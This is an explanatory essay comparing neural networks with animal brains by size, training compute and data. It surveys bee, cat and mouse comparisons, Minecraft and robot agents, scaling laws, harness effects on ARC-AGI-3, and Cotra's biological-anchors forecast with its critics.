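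Shor cites a discussion of the human brain that assumes 0.3 to 10 percent of the visual cortex is used to classify images. If the same share holds for a bee's mushroom bodies, the network's advantage falls to between 3 and 100 times. Shah's guess of 20 is within that range, but the share is speculative.

The comparison also leaves out learning. A network of this kind trains on tens of thousands of labelled images, whereas the bee had about 80 rewarded visits. The bee also had an advantage from evolution that nobody knows how to measure. So the study shows that a small network can match a bee at one task, but it gives little reason to think that a bee-sized network would do everything else a bee does.

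### LeCun's cat

In February 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the largest language models with a house cat in an interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). He estimated that a cat has about 1.6 trillion synapses, and that the largest models had about as many parameters. Yet he thought a cat could remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some degree, all much better than those models. He concluded that AI is "missing something conceptually big".

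If LeCun is right about what cats can do, his argument refutes the strongest claim about size, that a network will match an animal whose brain is the same size. It is weaker evidence about what the network lacks. A language model differs from a cat in its learning algorithm, in what it has learned from, and in having no body. A network the size of a cat's brain, trained on text, could therefore fail at a cat's tasks even if its learning algorithm were adequate.

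Several Language Log readers objected that much of a cat's brain runs its body and senses, so a language model of the same size has more parameters to spare for reasoning, which makes its failures look worse. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that LeCun's target is deep networks in general, which also analyse images and sound and increasingly control robots. He added that capable robot cats were still some way off.

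Liberman also suggested that a synapse probably does more than a parameter. If so, the models LeCun had in mind were smaller than a cat's brain, and the comparison is weaker evidence of what a cat-sized network could do.

The word "smart" is also ambiguous. Cats cannot summarise the news, as the post notes, and LeCun compared cats with AI systems only on abilities that cats have. He gave no test scores for either.

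LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops predictive world models. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

### Could a cat find diamonds?

Some people think that AI surpassed cats long ago, and their favourite example is VPT (Baker, Akkaya et al., *Video PreTraining*, 2022), an agent that OpenAI trained to play the building game Minecraft. OpenAI paid people to play while software recorded their key presses, then used the recordings to train a network to infer key presses from video. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. VPT learned from the labelled videos to imitate the players, and reinforcement learning then improved it.

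Making a diamond pickaxe requires gathering wood, making tools, mining stone and iron, smelting the iron and digging deep for diamonds. A skilled person needs more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. VPT found diamonds in about 20 percent of its ten-minute games and made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent. An agent that started from random parameters and learned from reward alone made almost no progress.

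In an online discussion, one person argued that no amount of reward would teach a cat to do this, even with its brain wired directly to the game's controls, because the chain of steps is too long. Another replied that this proves only a narrow skill, since a patient owner can teach a cat to respond to commands and do tricks, and it is unclear what teaching VPT those things would mean.

The first person then proposed the reverse test, using VPT's method to train an agent to live as a cat in a simulator, and expected the agent to do well. The critic agreed that success would be impressive, since a real cat starts with instincts that the agent would lack.

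Nobody has tried either experiment. It seems very likely that a cat would fail at Minecraft, but it would also have to learn without anything like the 70,000 hours of human recordings that VPT learned from. VPT has about 500 million parameters, roughly 1/3,200 of the number for a cat-sized network. If VPT is better than a cat at mining diamonds, the reason is that it learned from human recordings and the task was made for people, and its size contributed little.

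DreamerV3, the agent that learns mostly from its own world model, later found diamonds without human recordings, helped by a reward for each step along the way. Its network was also much smaller than a mouse's brain.

### The same tasks for children and machines

The Animal-AI environment allows a fairer comparison between animals and artificial networks. Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and Marta Halina launched it in 2019 as a simulated arena containing food, walls, ramps and transparent barriers. Many of its tasks copy experiments on animals. In a detour task, the agent has to move away from food it can see in order to reach it, much like the animals in the tube experiment. In an object permanence test, the agent has to act as though food still exists after it goes out of sight. Developers enter their agents without knowing the exact tests in advance.

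In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris and colleagues had 52 children aged 6 to 10 play some of the same tests as 30 agents from the first competition. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children were significantly better at detours, remembering hidden food and working out by elimination where food must be. The children also beat the competition's two best agents. Both groups did poorly at using tools.

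Mecattaf and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena without any extra training. They showed each language model images of the arena and let it steer with written commands. The models completed some of the tasks, but the children outperformed them.

This is the best support so far for the gap LeCun described, because the tests require the kind of physical sense he had in mind. However, developers have not disclosed the sizes of those three models, which are now two years old and several generations behind. Receiving still images and replying in text also handicaps a model, and the cats with the small plastic tube show how much an awkward setup can lower performance. The models were compared with children, and no cat or mouse has been tested in the arena, so the results do not show that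 the models performed worse than either animal would.

### Robots

A simulated arena is easier to act in than a real room. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun developed with colleagues at Meta, is the network based most directly on his ideas. Assran and colleagues describe it in a 2025 paper of the same name. It has about 1.2 billion parameters. It first trained on over a million hours of video, learning to predict hidden parts. It then used fewer than 62 hours of robot video to learn how a robot arm's movements change a scene.

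The team used the network to control robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It picked up a cup or a box and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. For each attempt, people had to supply pictures of the goal and the intermediate stages, so the network worked out only the movements between stages.

Another robot network from 2025, π0.5, handles longer jobs and has roughly 3 billion parameters in all. The company Physical Intelligence built it on a pretrained model of images and text and trained it on data from many kinds of robot. Mobile robots running π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, putting dishes in the sink and wiping up spills.

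Mice do not load sinks, but they can catch their own food and escape from cats, which neither robot could do. V-JEPA 2 has about 1 percent as many parameters as the lower estimate for a mouse's synapses, and π0.5 has about 2 percent. These networks learned to act in real rooms at the scale of a bee's brain, while the mouse- and cat-sized networks in LeCun's comparison had learned mainly from text. His comparison therefore still lacks a cat-sized network trained on vision and movement.

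## What besides parameter count decides how capable a system is?

Developers can make a network more capable without adding parameters by training it for longer or on better text, improving its design, letting it compute more before it answers, or letting it keep more of what it has already worked out. These factors can outweigh very large differences in size. On a broad exam, a 2025 language model with about as many parameters as a bee has synapses outscores GPT-3, which has about as many as a mouse has. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on a set of unfamiliar games, depending on which software managed its memory.

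### A bee-sized network that outscores GPT-3

The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its open Qwen3 models gives their MMLU scores. The table below also shows the loss that Hoffmann's re-fitted formula predicts for each model.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Qwen3-4B (2025) | Qwen3-0.6B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 4 billion | 0.6 billion |
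| Training text (tokens) | 300 billion | 36 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Predicted loss | 2.01 | 2.06 | 2.27 |
| MMLU score (guessing gives 25%) | 43.9% | about 73% | about 53% |

The smallest model, from Alibaba, has 1/290 of GPT-3's parameters and took less than half the compute to train, yet it answers more questions correctly. Alibaba trained it on 60,000 tokens per parameter, whereas networks of that size score at chance when developers train them on 20.

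The extra text is probably only part of the reason, because the formula takes it into account and still predicts a lower loss for GPT-3, though its predictions are rough when data and size are this far out of proportion. Better text likely explains the rest. Alibaba used earlier models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, code, and questions with answers, so Qwen3 had far more practice at this kind of task than GPT-3. Some of the exam questions may also have been in its training text, since they have been public since 2020. These doubts matter for a lead of 9 points but are less likely to explain away a lead of 29.

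Size still matters within the Qwen3 family. The two models were trained on the same amount of text, and the larger one scores 20 points higher.

The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher is cleaner, because one company trained both models with the same compute. Chinchilla performed better with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. The clearest evidence for the effect of design comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who compared transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, with an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM processes one token at a time and compresses all the earlier ones into a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can access each earlier token directly. With equal numbers of parameters, the two predicted the first tokens of a passage about equally well, but the LSTM did worse on later ones.

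More varied training also makes a network of a fixed size more capable, as DeepMind found when it enlarged the pool of tasks for its AdA agents. A network can memorise what to do in a few situations, but with billions it has to find rules that cover many at once, and those rules are more likely to work in new situations.

### How fast the requirements have fallen

GPT-3 and Qwen3 came out almost five years apart. If 0.6 billion parameters are now enough to beat GPT-3's exam score, the number of parameters needed has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, though this estimate is based on only one pair of models and one test.

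Researchers more often measure the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, describes an early attempt at this by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months.

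Frontier models have improved faster. The same post cites Epoch AI's estimate, taken from a 2025 review by John Crox, that better algorithms make training 3.0 times more efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months and falls 243-fold in five years. Astral Codex Ten adds that measured rates vary tenfold between tasks, because researchers have already found the easy improvements on easy tasks.

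The Qwen3 models cannot be used to confirm this rate, because Alibaba trained them far beyond the compute-optimal point. They took more compute to reach their scores than a larger network would have.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed in tests with about 500 members of the public. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are the programs that pass each game state to the model and carry out its moves.

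In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condensed the record when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
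|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the best results without and with the adapter, respectively. At equal reasoning effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low one. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the 62.7 percent run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra without the adapter at maximum effort.

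OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier, when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so in long games the model lost its early discoveries too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

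OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself. The gain came from training as well as the harness. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the adapter lets Astra work as it was trained to, and a model trained differently might gain less. ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and thinks a future system with general intelligence should not need the adapter.

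The other variable in the table is the amount of computation at the time of use. When a model reasons in writing, every token takes another pass through the network. Each pass can build on the results of earlier ones, so a network of fixed depth can complete a calculation that is too long for a single pass. In the Standard harness, going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised Astra's score by 45 points, although Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with a little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that such gains typically level off as thinking time increases. Jones found a similar trade-off in the board game Hex, where agents with more training needed less search to play equally well.

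Tools can also extend what a fixed network can do. In a third setup, Astra could run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

### Does training compute predict ability better than size?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2022 that the size of a network matters less than the total computation that goes into its learning. He multiplies the operations a system performs in each cycle by the number of cycles it learns for, and applies this to brains as well as machines. For a cat, he assumes 1.2 trillion synapses, each working 100 times a second for the 20 million seconds (about eight months) it takes to grow up:

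1.2 × 10¹² × 100 × 2 × 10⁷ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

The table lists some of his other estimates and adds Ho's figure for one XLand agent.

| System | Computation spent on learning |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| One XLand agent (Ho) | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, the Minecraft agent | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human, to about age 30 | 10²⁵ |

Cannell thinks this ranking matches most people's sense of how capable these systems are. He explains learning as a search through possible circuits. A small network that trains for a long time can search as widely as a large one that trains briefly, so the two can end up with similar abilities.

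Hoffmann's formula supports a version of this claim for language models. The networks in the next table all use the same training compute as GPT-3, but they divide it differently between parameter count and amount of training text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 2.01 |
| 51 billion | 1.03 trillion | 1.99 |
| 16 billion | 3.3 trillion | 2.01 |
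| 1 billion | 52 trillion | 2.19 |

A network with 16 billion parameters should match GPT-3 at an eleventh of the size and with no extra compute. But the billion-parameter network falls well behind, and below about 6 billion parameters no amount of text would bring the predicted loss down to 2.01. In an online discussion of Cannell's idea, one reply made the same point: longer training can make up for a smaller size only if the network is still large enough to contain a good solution. Cannell allows for this by assuming that size and data stay roughly in proportion. His list also includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed far more computation than any brain but learned nothing.

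The comparison with animals is weaker. The XLand agent ranks below a fly by parameter count but equals a cat by Cannell's measure, training compute. If training compute alone determined capability, the agent should have coped better with the chasm. Cannell could fairly reply that XLand offers much less varied experience than a cat's world, but that would mean capability depends on the variety of experience as well as the amount of compute.

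The brain estimates are also uncertain. A human synapse passes a signal only about once a second on average, but Cannell counts about a hundred operations for each signal because he thinks an artificial network would need about that many to do the same work. Without that multiplier, the cat's total falls to 2.4 × 10¹⁹. He also chose which systems to compare, and few of them do the same tasks, so ranking VPT against a raven relies mostly on intuition.

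### Are parameters worth more than synapses?

GPT-3 has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as a person has synapses, and on some readings of neuroscience each synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), doubts that GPT-3 knows as little as 1/100,000 of what a person knows, and asks what the other 99,999 parts would be. He finds 1/1,000 more plausible, but that would mean brains use their synapses wastefully. A participant in one online exchange went further, guessing that one language model parameter is equivalent to 10 to 100 synapses, at least with today's very long training.

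One reply in that exchange was that GPT-3 does one thing at or above the human level, while a brain does many other things too. This is a good reason not to base an exchange rate between parameters and synapses on language alone. In a separate debate about GPT-4, one side suggested that brains use many synapses poorly because each synapse can adjust only to local signals, whereas a network's training algorithm computes how every parameter affected the final error. The other side answered that a brain also learns by forming and pruning connections.

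Cannell's account could explain the difference without assuming that either is better built. Compute-optimal language models train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A mouse that lives for two years has over 2,000 synapses for every second of its life. Such a brain is a large network with brief training, and many of its synapses may contribute little, just as GPT-3 has more parameters than it could use well with the amount of text it was trained on.

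### Learning from very little

The same ratio raises the harder question of how the mouse learns anything. The puzzle is clearest in people, because we can count the words they take in. Cannell estimates that a person has taken in about 3 billion words, or 6 billion tokens, by the age of 30. GPT-3 trained on 50 times as much text, and Qwen3 on 6,000 times as much.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* considers and rejects the usual explanations. One is that the senses supply an enormous amount of data besides words, but Branwen objects that most of it is repetitive and that blind or deaf people often reason as well as anyone else. Another is that children choose what to learn from, but they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times, and Branwen's mother remembers him spending weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the noise. The brain may also use a better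 learning rule, but none of the brain-like rules that researchers have proposed has outperformed the standard method for training networks.

Having a body might also make a system more capable. Branwen dismisses this, citing Gato and arguing that training on robot data has not improved networks at other tasks. But Gato's results were mixed. Pretraining on all its data helped with some new control tasks and not with others.

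Evolution may also contribute to capability, because a newborn animal does not start from random connections. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. But Cannell notes that a genome can hold only as much information as a very small brain, so it cannot specify most of the synapses in a large one. It could still supply a good starting layout and useful instincts, which are not included in a count of the words a learner has received.

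Branwen suspects that brains learn well from little data because they are far too large for it and make big, rough adjustments, which push them past memorised details towards general rules. He suggests testing this by training networks with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with much larger adjustments than usual. If he is right, training a cat-sized network with the standard ratio of text to parameters would lead us to underestimate what it can do. Branwen himself calls the idea "unlikely", and Kaplan and colleagues found that networks do worse when they are too large for their data, though they did not train networks in the way he describes.

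Networks can learn quickly after pretraining, so the puzzle may be narrower than the word counts suggest. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency of this kind to keep separating people from machines. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, which makes them much easier to learn from than the garden a kitten explores. Still, the result suggests that networks need so much data mainly to acquire general knowledge, and less to apply it to something new.

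### From a brain to a training budget

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. Cotra worked out what training a brain-sized network would take, rather than assuming that its size alone would make it intelligent.

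She begins with the brain's computation, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She allows the artificial network ten times as much, or 10¹⁶, because the designs of 2020 seemed cruder than evolution's.

Cotra then estimates the number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter on each pass. To run at human speed, it would need 0.1 to 10 passes a second, judging by how often synapses fire and how fast people talk and react. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain.

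The last step is the training compute:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the network needs, according to a scaling law like those for language models. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience that goes into one data point. Epoch AI defines it as the data required to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse.

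A network that predicts text gets feedback on every token, so its horizon is about a second or less. A network that answers customers' calls might get feedback on the whole job only when the call ends, after several minutes. But Cotra expects its effective horizon to be shorter, because much of the job is learning to write sensible English, and the network can get feedback on that word by word. Skills that natural selection may have shaped over whole generations are at the other extreme, because the effect of a change shows up years later.

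The amount of experience a network needs depends heavily on the horizon, the time each data point takes. If a mouse-sized network needs 2.8 trillion data points and each takes one second, it needs 89,000 years of experience, which many copies could gather in parallel. If each takes two minutes, the length of an XLand episode, it needs over 10 million years. Cotra calls the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate is about 10³¹ FLOP with short horizons and 10³⁸ with long ones.

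She also considered three other anchors:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in the brains of all animals over the whole of evolutionary history.
- The genome anchor keeps the brain's computation but gives the network only as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

The lifetime anchor shows why the data puzzle matters for forecasts. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ in total, three times what GPT-3's training took. The short-horizon estimate is ten million times the brain's total. A factor of ten comes from Cotra's allowance for cruder designs, and the remaining factor of a million comes from assuming that networks will need a million times as much experience as a person gets.

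According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra combined the six anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to estimate a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

### The argument from 20 watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was mistaken. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues that they use computation just as differently. He thinks we fail to notice this only because we understand so little about how either one turns computation into thought.

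He notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does at a glance must fit into roughly 100 sequential steps, with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps, so some tasks that need a vast number of parallel operations in a brain could take far fewer operations on a chip. He thinks the compute that AI requires depends on how much its builders know, and falls as they learn more. Biology provides only one data point, which is about evolution's methods rather than ours.

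He also points to an earlier failed prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had already argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the method is for putting an upper bound on the date rather than pinpointing it. If developers could eventually afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have done so by then or found a cheaper way. A cleverer training method would bring the date forward, so the upper bound would still hold. In reply to Yudkowsky, he added that Moravec's guess looks good next to the common view in 1988 that nothing of the kind was close.

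This answers the 20-watt argument only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky doubted it would, and suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a human brain with the training methods of the time, would level off not far above GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a similar design would be a strong contender. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-3 with networks of the same broad type, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, and no language model with a published size comes near 300 trillion parameters, so Yudkowsky's exact prediction remains untested.

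### How the forecast has fared

We can already check the inputs to Cotra's forecast, though not its median date of 2052. Astral Codex Ten reports that she came close on spending and the price of computation. Her worst error was in algorithms, which she expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch's estimate is 200 percent. She had relied mainly on the AlexNet study, rounded its rate down, and said that she had researched this part least.

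Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, the mistake compounds quickly. Effective compute, which is the available compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold her figures implied. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

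This outcome partly supports both sides. Progress has followed measurable trends in compute, as Cotra assumed and Yudkowsky doubted. But her largest error was in how fast people learn to build AI with less compute, which Yudkowsky said biology could not reveal. Marius Hobbhahn, who had estimated the XLand agent's size, also criticised the model for treating such rates as single fixed values, which made its forecast overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those now described as typical on Astral Codex Ten.

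Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates the gain from ten times the effective compute at about one standard deviation, based on how successive OpenAI models did in programming and mathematics contests. An estimate based on the correlation between brain size and IQ in people gives two to six standard deviations. That second method extrapolates far beyond the observed range, because human brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten.

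For mouse- and cat-sized networks, these growth rates matter more than the exact synapse count. At 20 tokens per parameter, the cat-sized network takes 130 times as much compute to train as the mouse-sized one. Developers would need almost four years to get from the mouse-sized network to the cat-sized one at the rate Cotra's figures implied, but only two at Epoch's rate.
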